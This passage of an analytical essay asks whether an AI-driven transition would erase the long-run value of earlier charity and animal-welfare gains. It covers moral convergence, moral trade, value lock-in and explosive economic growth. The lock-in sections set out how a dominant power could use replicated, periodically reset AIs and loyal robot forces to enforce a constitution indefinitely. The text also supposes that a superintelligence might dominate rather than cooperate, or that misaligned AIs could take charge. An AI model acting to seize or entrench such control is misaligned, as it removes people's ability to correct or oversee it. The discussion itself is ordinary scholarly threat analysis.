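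Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replied that moral arguments have often won for the wrong reasons. Some contained factual errors, some went unchallenged because the people who would have objected were in no position to do so, and some succeeded among people who already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary. Smith's conclusion would need support from historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning. Smith had also hoped that moral thinking would improve as religion declined, but Sobel pointed out that this hope undermines the historical evidence, since much past agreement relied on religious authority.

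In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his original defence of convergence a failure. To show why, he imagines two excellent philosophers who each consider all of the other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian, and the other thinks morality rests on principles that people could agree to. We can't say which of them reasoned badly without first assuming which moral view is right, and that would be circular because convergence was supposed to establish that there are moral truths.

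Smith has since developed a different argument, based on what it is to be an agent. An agent acts on its desires and beliefs, so we can rank agents by how well they do this, much as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. An ideal agent would reliably do what it had most reason to do, even if circumstances changed. But its own later desires or other agents might get in the way. Its success would be more secure if ideal agents all wanted everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with one another. Smith concludes that any reflective agent without these desires is open to rational criticism. He counts kangaroos and magpies as simple agents, so "everyone" might well include hens.

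If this argument works, every AI capable of reflection has the same basic moral obligations as we do. But some AIs might not fulfil them, since an agent can deserve criticism and carry on regardless. The argument seems least persuasive for a superintelligence. Cooperation makes an agent's success more secure when others might be able to stop it, but a sufficiently powerful AI could get much the same security by dominating everyone else.

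| If this view is correct | Would reflection lead to the same beliefs? | Would people or AIs act on them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realism, and moral beliefs motivate by themselves | Probably, among those willing to reflect | Yes, but some may avoid reflecting |
| Realism, and moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves | Probably | Only if they also want to do what is right |
| Good is whatever a person now prefers | No, because people prefer different things | Yes, each on their own preferences |
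| Good is what a person would prefer after ideal reflection | Only if different ways of reflecting lead to the same place | Only if they accept what their ideal selves would want |
| Smith's 2024 view | They would share basic obligations | Not necessarily |

Today's attitudes could matter even in the cases where beliefs probably converge. These attitudes include people's willingness to reflect and their desire to do what is right when it requires sacrifice, and earlier work could change both.

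### How much agreement the reset claim needs

MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1 per cent. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it slightly after further analysis.

The estimate concerns how much of the possible value a future would achieve, so it need not count against the benevolent version. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of that value. A civilisation could abolish disease, poverty and farming, solving all the problems that earlier work had tackled, and still fall far short of the best possible future because it filled distant galaxies with the wrong kind of happiness.

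The reset claim therefore requires much less agreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for. They imagine two moral views that each rank improvements by priority. Both lists start with easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty, and they differ only much further down. Malaria and worms are near the top of almost everyone's list, so people could eliminate both without ever agreeing on the ideal future. Cages are lower on most lists and missing from some. Lasting disagreement seems most likely over digital minds or how many people there should be.

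Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt the popular idea that humans would converge with one another but AIs would not. Human preferences are too vague to pick out one future, so if people do converge, the cause is probably something that would affect any thinking being, such as the strength of the arguments. They think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or a fair share of humans, AIs and even aliens do.

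They recommend acting mainly as if many beings could converge on the same values, because there is more to gain if they can. If nobody converges, the obvious way to promote your values is to acquire power. But a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would gain less than a millionth of what total control would be worth to them. If many beings would converge, the whole future is worth more, and making it slightly better could achieve more than that. For animal advocates, this supports making sure that people with power can and do reflect, and somewhat weakens the case for spreading one particular conclusion.

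### Agreement among AIs

Agreement between today's AI models would be weak evidence that different starting values lead to the same outcome, because companies train the models on much the same human writing. That is probably why the models in Kauk's survey gave such similar estimates of extinction risk. For a real test, developers would have to give models very different values, leave them free to revise those values, and see whether they end up agreeing. They would also have to rule out that training had taught the models to give the same answers.

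For now, companies that give their models a constitution expect its wording to matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that two people who agree today could end up with very little in common if they rely on superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities, and perhaps later alter their own minds.

### Trade between people with different values

People who disagree can still get much of what they want. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values who are competing for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose one group mainly wants to end animal farming, another mainly wants to settle distant galaxies, and each has an even chance of winning complete control. A deal might give each group 95 per cent of what it wants, which is much better than a 50 per cent chance of getting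 everything.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of moral trade is the most likely route to a very good future. It works best when groups want different things. People with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, took the other galaxies, and both would be nearly satisfied. Trade works badly between two groups that each want every available resource for their own specific purpose. Even groups that seem alike may have little to offer each other, so worshippers of two rival gods might find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with one another.

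For hens, trade would mean that people who care about them pay others to give up cages. If everyone else would accept a payment worth 0.1 per cent of the world's resources, a group that controlled 1 per cent could easily afford it, but a group with 0.05 per cent could not. Winning more people over would matter a great deal if it raised the group's share above 0.1 per cent, and much less after that.

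With trade, the outcome therefore still depends on starting shares of power, although a small share may be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which as few as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today, both reaches the right moral view and wants to use most of their resources to act on it. But if only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will care. Suppose ten leaders control the transition and are as likely to care about hens as anyone else. If 1 per cent of the public cares enough to bargain for hens, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one leader does. If 10 per cent of the public cares, the chance is 65 per cent. With a thousand leaders, at least one would almost certainly care in both cases. Real leaders aren't a random sample of the public, but the calculation shows why earlier changes in attitudes could matter most when power is concentrated.

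The rules also affect the outcome. A majority could ban something that a minority values highly, and the result of any negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. Timing matters too, because people may be easy to satisfy while they still want ordinary comforts but may want every additional galaxy once they are extremely rich.

Threats could make trade work against the people who care most about an outcome. Someone who doesn't mind animal suffering could threaten to cause a lot of it unless animal advocates handed over their resources. The more the advocates cared about animals, the more that person could demand. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth.

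### The years before agreement

Even complete convergence would not change what happened before it. People kill around 200 million chickens a day, or 73 billion a year. Suppose reflection would lead the world to stop farming chickens by 2050 whatever anyone does now, but a change in attitudes would make it stop in 2045 instead. Both histories would end with the same values and no chicken farms, but at the current rate, about 365 billion fewer chickens would have lived and died on farms in the history where farming ended earlier.

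Superintelligence might shorten the wait, since it could do a lot of reflecting quickly. But people would still have to decide to listen, and they might refuse for years. Until they listened, their existing attitudes would determine how they used their new power over animals.

Forethought discusses moral views on which there is a limit to how much good the future can contain, and no amount of good can fully make up for the bad. On these views, every atrocity permanently lowers the value of the best history still possible, even if everyone later converges on the right values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this has little practical importance, because anyone who holds such a view should usually worry more about atrocities over the long term. Whether the argument applies to factory farming depends on whether later happiness can make up for the suffering of chickens.

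## Whether the transition could fix present conditions in place

If people and AIs don't come to agree, the transition could keep existing conditions in place, contrary to the reset claim. Whoever holds power at the time might use AI to preserve their own values and laws, so conditions that happened to exist in the 2030s could last for millions of years.

Researchers call this lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most widely used definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that moment, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial chance afterward. They are most concerned with global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a reduced set and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

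On this definition, lock-in doesn't require anything to stay as it was. Human extinction counts, and so would a world in which ten people write a new constitution and AI enforces it for ever, even if the constitution isn't based on any earlier law, charity or campaign. Lock-in and the reset claim can therefore both be true. An earlier gain survives only if it helped determine which outcome the world settled into.

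### How an AI could enforce a constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a power that dominates the world after AGI and wants to keep some constitution indefinitely. It could do this in four steps:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AI the means to enforce it, for example by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AI when the text is unclear.
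3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Restart the original AI from time to time to check that the working AIs, which have gone on learning, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. Ordinary writing preserves much less than a stored mind would. An institution could ask a stored mind about an unforeseen technology, which it cannot do with the Bible's writers.

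Keeping several copies protects data against physical damage. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and the institution trusts the majority. With three copies, the chance of error is about three in a million, and with five it is about one in a hundred million. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, which is why they should be far apart.

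Copying doesn't stop an AI from changing its mind, however. An AI that runs a country has to learn about the world, and learning might alter its goals even if the hardware works perfectly. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests frequently resetting the working AIs to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested. For a difficult decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each the facts in a different order and take a vote. A cautious enough institution could forbid the copies to hear any argument that kept changing their minds, and an extreme one could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

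Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would build it. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate could manage that. Barring interference by aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. This assumes that people can align AI of roughly human ability. It wouldn't need to be fast or cheap, since a dominant institution could ban its competitors. If nobody solves alignment, they expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, so human politics wouldn't continue as usual then either.

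Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty without a world government, provided each could verify that the other's military AIs were loyal to the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, points out that such a treaty could last even after both sides came to regret it.

### Why the future might change less than the past

Past rulers also wanted their regimes to last, and nearly all failed. MacAskill thinks this is weak evidence about the future, because AI could remove the causes of their failure. Some technologies would give people more control over what comes after them, and other developments would leave fewer things that could disrupt their plans. The table combines his reasons with those in *AGI and Lock-in*.

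| What has upset regimes | Example | What could prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign attack | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | One dominant power, or weapons that make defence much easier than attack |
| The death of leaders | Successors changed the course of Soviet and Chinese communism | AI rulers, or humans who no longer age |
| New generations | Children reject their parents' values | The ability to choose the preferences of new AIs, and perhaps of children |
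| A change of heart | A believer loses faith | The ability to edit one's own mind and make a belief permanent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup | AI soldiers and police with fixed loyalties |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, when there is nothing important left to invent |
| Disasters and mistakes | A drought or a bad plan brings down a government | Better forecasting, and copies of everything essential |

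MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had trained an AI to imitate him closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. But extending a dictator's life might matter less than this example suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so the case for lock-in also depends heavily on AI dealing with rivals and rebels.

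Designing new beings could have a larger effect, even without a dictator. If most of the beings created after AGI are AIs, somebody will choose their preferences. If parents, companies and governments each pass on the moral views of their time, together they could stop those views from changing. A dictator could use the same technology to create beings who sincerely support the regime, and then wouldn't need to spy on them.

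Space settlement could also make an early distribution of power permanent. The distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to capture. If so, the groups that first acquired star systems could keep them, and later trade would start from that first division. MacAskill thinks large-scale settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate technology.

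### From ten years to indefinitely

A regime doesn't need all of this technology at the start. Suppose a world government can secure its power for ten years. It might use those ten years to find ways of securing the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone can enforce a constitution for ever, and he thinks such a process could probably be started already.

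The process of fixing values in place could even have started in the eighteenth century. By putting liberal values into the US Constitution, the American founders helped those values survive, modified but recognisable, for some 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AI then enforces institutions based on the same ideas, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked.

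That is possible, but only some of what the Constitution established has lasted. It protected slavery, and those protections were gone within eighty years. The founders also had a kind of influence that few charities or campaigns have, because they were writing the basic law of a country that became the most powerful in the world.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, so matters such as who holds power and what values they adopt would account for more than a sixth of today's variance. About two thirds of the variance would remain in 2100, which means that much more would stay open than be settled this century. Measured by standard deviation, the square root of variance, the spread would shrink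 by only about 18 per cent.

In an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill said lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much and said the answer might depend a lot on what lock-in meant. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the weaker claim that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction.

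### Whether any power could keep its values stable

The economist Robin Hanson is much more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". Immortal beings could also keep competing with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI very quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he doubts will happen.

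The comparison with cities is weaker than it looks. A city changes partly because its inhabitants do, and it can't bring back its founders to ask whether they still approve. Software rots largely because the machines and programs around it change, and a dominant institution could prevent those changes if it accepted stagnation. But Hanson has a point about AIs that have to keep learning. Human values seem to be mixed up with our habits and beliefs, and if an AI's are too, nobody can be sure that new experiences won't change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they can't rule out every source of drift, and no AI has run for long enough to test their remedies.

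Competition is a harder problem. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, replied to an earlier version of Hanson's objection in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He accepted that advanced technology is less likely to end rivalry between societies than to end ageing or natural disasters. But he thought rivalry might still end, because a few months' lead in AI could be worth centuries of technological progress, the great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could be too hard to attack.

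A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggested that if several immortal powers with different values kept fighting, natural selection would operate on them. Karnofsky thought such competition might predictably fill the galaxy with digital beings that work constantly and do little except strive for resources. This would threaten earlier moral progress, because concern for animals would survive only if it helped its holders to compete. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that competition would favour particular values. An AI that cares about hens and one that doesn't both have reason to build a strong army first, and might be equally good at it.

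Another argument for lock-in is that a society can enter it at any time but may never be able to leave. This makes lock-in likely eventually, though not necessarily soon. If the chance were 1 per cent a century, it would take about 6,900 years to reach even odds. A law from 2030 would have to survive ordinary politics for all that time before lock-in made it permanent.

Hanson also expects Earth's civilisation to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word. That hardly matters for whether a reform made in 2030 will outlast the 2040s.

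Hanson makes a more practical objection to MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill's book proposed giving humanity time to reflect before making any irreversible choices, which would require institutions strong enough to restrain competition. Hanson thinks those institutions would be a likely route to lock-in. The book recognised a similar problem, which it called a "lock-in paradox", since preventing a bad lock-in may require making some institutions permanent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Expiry dates would limit the damage from bad laws and constitutions, but good ones would also need repeated renewal.

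If Hanson is right, the reset claim becomes more plausible for moral attitudes, because values would go on changing after AI arrived. The effects of a shift in public opinion achieved in 2030 would then probably fade.

### What a particular gain would need

Even if lock-in does happen around the transition, most earlier gains could be left out of it. For a particular one to last this way, three more things have to be true:

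1. The gain, or something it has caused, still exists when people make the decisive choices.
2. It influences the people or AIs who make them.
3. We know whether that influence is for better or worse. Otherwise we can't count it as a benefit in advance.

Higher pay after deworming may come too late to be fixed in place, because the decisive choices could be made before the treated children earn their first wage. If those choices come later, the extra pay could have a permanent effect in one odd scenario that MacAskill considers, where governments auction star systems to the highest bidder. Slightly richer people could then own slightly more of the universe forever, though a Kenyan worker bidding against billionaires could buy very little.

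He also raises the option of dividing space equally among everyone. That would make the extra pay irrelevant, but a child saved by a bed net would get a full share, leaving everyone else's very slightly smaller. The child survives whether or not lock-in happens, but lock-in could affect whether the child grows up under a regime that treats people decently.

A cage-free pledge is unlikely to become permanent, because it is one company's promise and whoever writes a permanent constitution probably won't consider egg production. A law that protects animals is more likely to be copied into later institutions, but that might not be good for hens. If the law also guaranteed the right to keep hens in barns, it could preserve farming that would otherwise have died out. Vaintrob and West imagined a similar outcome, in which an AI keeps farms open to run them properly.

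Attitudes have the best chance of lasting, because people draw on them when they decide what new minds should value. Even a temporary gain in attitudes could therefore become permanent. For example, a campaign might lead a majority to care about farmed animals in 2038, when they would otherwise have come to do so in 2045. The campaign would make a lasting difference through this route if people fixed the values of future AIs in 2040, but not if they did so in 2036 or 2050. If the date is equally likely to be any year from 2030 to 2064, the chance that it falls in the seven years from 2038 to 2044 is 20 per cent.

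The other two premises reduce the expected benefit further. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the people who decide take any notice of public opinion, and that greater concern for animals has a 70 per cent chance of improving the result and a 30 per cent chance of making it equally much worse, perhaps because animal lovers insist on preserving wild habitats along with the starvation and disease in them. With these invented numbers, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 2 per cent of what a certain and permanent improvement would be worth. If the improvement would last a million years, 2 per cent of its value could still be more than everything the campaign achieves before the transition. But if the influence is as likely to do harm as good, the expected benefit is zero however long the effects last.

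MacAskill's own suggestions concern decisions much closer to the possible moment of lock-in. They include preventing dictatorship, working out what rights AIs should have, improving the values that developers give them, and adding a clause to space law that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He does not include global health charities or campaigns for farmed animals. He was looking only for ways to improve the long-term future, so their omission is not evidence against bed nets as a way of saving children now. An animal advocate who wants to influence what gets locked in could look for similarly direct opportunities, such as helping to shape the constitutions that AI companies write for their models.

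## How explosive growth changes the worth of earlier gains

In the growth version of the reset claim, the economy expands so quickly that a gain made in 2026 hardly matters to the people who still have it in 2050. This requires growth to speed up enormously while the gain's benefits are still arriving, and the benefits to be of a kind that matters less to richer people. It doesn't require an AI with good values or a constitution that lasts forever.

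The usual threshold for explosive growth comes from Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, and Davidson asked whether it could grow ten times as fast, by 30 per cent a year. To find how long output takes to grow tenfold:

years to grow tenfold = ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

Output takes about 78 years to grow tenfold at 3 per cent a year, and about 9 years at 30 per cent. Over a working life of 40 years, it would roughly triple at 3 per cent. At 30 per cent it would grow by a factor of about 36,000, if growth could continue at that rate for so long.

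### Why growth might explode

People already reinvest part of what they produce in new machines. But a workshop that doubles its machines without hiring anyone doesn't double its output, because somebody has to run the new ones. People can build machines faster than the workforce grows, so labour limits how fast the economy grows.

AI could remove that limit by letting machines do the workers' jobs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models that they revised in 2025, show what follows in the simplest case:

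output = (A × machines) + (B × workers)

Here A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, and B is what one worker produces. Suppose a machine can build half a machine in a year, society reinvests 70 per cent of what machines produce, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by (0.7 × 0.5) − 0.05, or 30 per cent a year. Output soon grows at nearly the same rate, even if nobody invents anything. If A also rises, growth keeps accelerating.

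Automating research would create another loop, in which higher output pays for more artificial researchers, whose ideas raise output again. This loop is less certain, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek report that, across the whole economy, research effort has to grow by about 3 per cent for technology to improve by 1 per cent. At that rate the loop would gradually weaken if AI did all the research but people still had to do the production. The ratio looks much more favourable in computing, where 1 per cent more research effort on semiconductors has come with an improvement of about 5 per cent, though some of that may have come from advances in other industries.

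The number of virtual researchers could also grow quickly. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combined the loops in a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. AI did all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and simulated growth still became infinite within six years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the result means that the loops overcame diminishing returns until the model stopped being realistic.

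### What could hold it back

The main objection from economists is that output depends on many tasks that can't replace one another. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives an example quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer does sums almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which sums to do. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

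The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy and nothing else changes:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

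They assume that work people could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinitely productive AI in all of that work would raise output by just under a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it would raise output by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple it. Output would rise further as people moved into the remaining jobs. Much of the disagreement about growth is about the value of σ. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also thinks that weak links explain most of the gap between the two groups.

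Land, energy and minerals could also limit growth, because they can't be multiplied as machines can. Trammell and Korinek doubt this will matter much soon, since natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income and people use less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the ground. If resources keep a 5 per cent share, they will stop growth from accelerating without limit, but full automation would still raise the steady growth rate more than tenfold. A resource that nothing could replace would limit growth much more.

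Lawmakers might also keep some links weak on purpose, for example by requiring a human official to approve every new drug. In one of Jones and Tonetti's cases, 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

### The forecasts against the current figures

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several older estimates, which vary widely. Daron Acemoglu's work implies that AI adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth over a decade, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that growth could reach 30 per cent or more by the end of this decade. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half, if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour.

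Newer work hasn't narrowed the range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists and several other groups, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations with GATE, an Epoch AI model that links spending on AI to the share of work AI can do. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows.

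| Source | Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to grow tenfold at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | All things considered | 2.5% | 93 |
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% in 2050 | 67 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines keep improving at their historical pace | 2.5% by 2075 | 93 |
| Jones and Tonetti | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | Nearly 10% by 2040 | About 25 |
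| Potlogea and Ho, with added obstacles | AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% | 20 |
| Potlogea and Ho, standard settings | AI can do 30% of tasks | Over 20% | Under 13 |
| Potlogea and Ho, standard settings | AI can do 50 to 70% of tasks | Over 30% | Under 9 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes early | At least 30% by 2040 | Under 9 |

Jones and Tonetti's figures are for income per person, the economists' are for total American output, and GATE's are for the whole world. These differences in what they measure hardly matter, because the figures differ by a factor of ten.

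The economists forecast surprisingly low growth even if AI progresses rapidly. In that scenario, robots could help in any home or factory, and AI was as cheap and reliable as the people it replaced. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the median economist was 80 per cent confident that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 per cent under those conditions. Respondents cited the decades earlier technologies took to raise productivity, the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. The delays are a good reason to doubt 30 per cent growth in 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt it in 2050. Growth at the pace of the last two centuries was also unprecedented before the Industrial Revolution.

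GATE has the opposite problem, since its standard settings produce growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a commitment of $500 billion looked huge. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident either way, which seems right.

American growth has been strong lately but far from explosive. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). But quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent in the fourth. Some of the latest growth came from building AI rather than using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and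 related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, though imports of chips and similar goods offset part of the effect on output.

Output per hour worked is a better guide to whether AI is replacing labour. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the same quarter, according to the first estimate reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the full year it rose by 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate, it would take about 111 years to grow tenfold.

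This is weak evidence about the 2040s. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at their historical pace, growth looks the same for 75 years whether AI eventually takes over every task or some tasks always need people. Their faster case is easier to check because it has growth passing 6 per cent by 2030. Some people expect no gradual build-up. Yudkowsky, for example, has said he mainly expects growth to stay at 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

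### What extra money is worth to a richer person

If growth explodes and the people a charity helped become rich along with everyone else, extra money would do less for them. Whether they would become rich is a separate question.

Economists often represent this by taking the logarithm of income as a measure of how well off a person is:

wellbeing = ln(income)

value of a small extra sum ≈ extra sum ÷ income

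On this measure, $100 is worth about 0.1 to a person with an income of $1,000 and about 0.01 to a person with an income of $10,000, so a tenfold rise in income cuts the value of a fixed sum to about a tenth. But a 10 per cent raise is worth the same at any income, ln(1.1), though it comes to $100 for the poorer person and $1,000 for the richer one.

The logarithm may be too generous to the rich. A more general formula has an exponent, η, that sets how quickly extra money loses its value:

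wellbeing = income^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η)

value of a small fixed sum is proportional to income^(−η)

value of a given percentage rise is proportional to income^(1 − η)

As η approaches 1, the results approach those of the logarithm. Joshi reports that GiveWell used an η of 1.59 and considers this reasonable compared with other published estimates. With this η, when income grows tenfold, a small fixed sum keeps 10^(−1.59) of its value, or less than 3 per cent. A 10 per cent raise keeps 10^(−0.59), or about a quarter.

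The same formula produces the 1.7 percentage points of GiveWell's discount rate that account for people getting richer. If incomes grow by 3 per cent a year and η is 1.59, the value of a percentage gain falls by about 1.7 per cent a year. With 30 per cent growth, it would fall by about 14 per cent a year. Someone sure of explosive growth therefore has a much stronger reason to raise GiveWell's rate than someone worried about a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

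Nobody has tested these curves at the incomes that explosive growth would bring. Economists estimate η from people alive today, and it could be quite different for someone a thousand times richer than a Kenyan labourer.

### Forty years of higher pay

For deworming, it matters whether the pills add a fixed sum or a percentage to a worker's pay. A healthier, better-schooled worker probably gets more done in any job, so a percentage seems more natural. The table adds up 40 years of benefits for a child who starts work just as growth takes off. The first year's benefit counts as one unit, and the calculation is based on the worker's pay growing as fast as the economy.

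| How deworming raises pay | How the value of money falls | 3% growth | 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By a fixed percentage | Logarithm | 40 | 40 |
| By a fixed percentage | Exponent of 1.59 | 29 | 7 |
| By a fixed sum | Logarithm | 24 | 4.3 |
| By a fixed sum | Exponent of 1.59 | 18 | 2.9 |

Explosive growth could remove five sixths of deworming's later value, or none of it. With the exponent that GiveWell used and a gain that is a percentage of income, it removes about three quarters, compared with ordinary growth. Most of the remaining value comes in the first few years of work, before the worker is rich.

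The fixed sums in the table also assume that workers spend the extra money as it comes in. In an economy where machines multiply by 30 per cent a year, investments might earn a similar return. A worker who invested an extra $100 before the take-off could then have about $1,000 by the time everyone's income had grown tenfold. If wellbeing is logarithmic in income, that $1,000 would add as much wellbeing as the $100 would have at the start. But poor families usually need the money for food or school fees, and few can invest in the machines.

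### If human work loses its price

Wages don't have to grow as fast as the economy. The process that makes growth explosive also reduces labour's share of income, in most of these models towards zero. Wages depend on both the size of the economy and labour's share of it, so a tiny share of a vast economy could still be more than people earn today.

Trammell and Korinek find that economic theory doesn't determine how wages would change. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise rapidly because each person has so much equipment to work with. If machines can do everything a person can, wages may stay where they are, or could even fall if owners find it more profitable to build robots than tools for human workers.

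People might still find work in fields such as childcare, sport and religious services, where customers care that a human does the job. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses, even though cars replaced them. But Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects people to find jobs only while they are cheaper than AI. They would have to accept very low wages to compete with a superintelligence that could run on a few cents' worth of electricity.

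This could reduce the value of deworming more than the falling value of money does, because a percentage gain in pay keeps its value only while pay remains the main source of income. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a year, $100 of it because of the pills, and public payments then bring the worker's total income to $10,000. If the wage stays at $1,000, the pills still add $100, but on the logarithmic measure that is worth about a tenth as much as before. If the wage falls to $100 and total income is still $10,000, the pills add about $10, worth about a hundredth as much. If nobody will pay for human work, they add nothing.

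But wages would probably rise before they fell. When machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on those that are left, and each hour of their work becomes more valuable. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model of an economy where machines gradually take over every task, wages rise at first and then collapse. A child who started work while wages were high could gain more from deworming than people now expect, though perhaps not for long.

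### Lives, pain and the size of the economy

The curve that makes extra income less valuable as people get richer makes saving a life more valuable, because the person saved gains the whole of each later year, including everything their income lets them do. Suppose life is just worth living on $250 a year. On the logarithmic measure, a year on $1,000 is then worth ln(1,000 ÷ 250), or 1.4, and a year on $10,000 is worth 3.7. Tenfold growth therefore makes each year of a saved child's life about 2.7 times as valuable, or about 1.6 times with the exponent of 1.59.

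Many people would object to valuing a year of life by the income of the person who lives it, since this seems to make poor people's lives worth less. Anyone who rejects valuing it by income should give the year the same value before and after the growth. Growth doesn't reduce the year's value under either approach.

Growth by itself also does not reduce the gain from a cage-free pledge, because a hen suffers as much in a cage no matter how rich her owner is.

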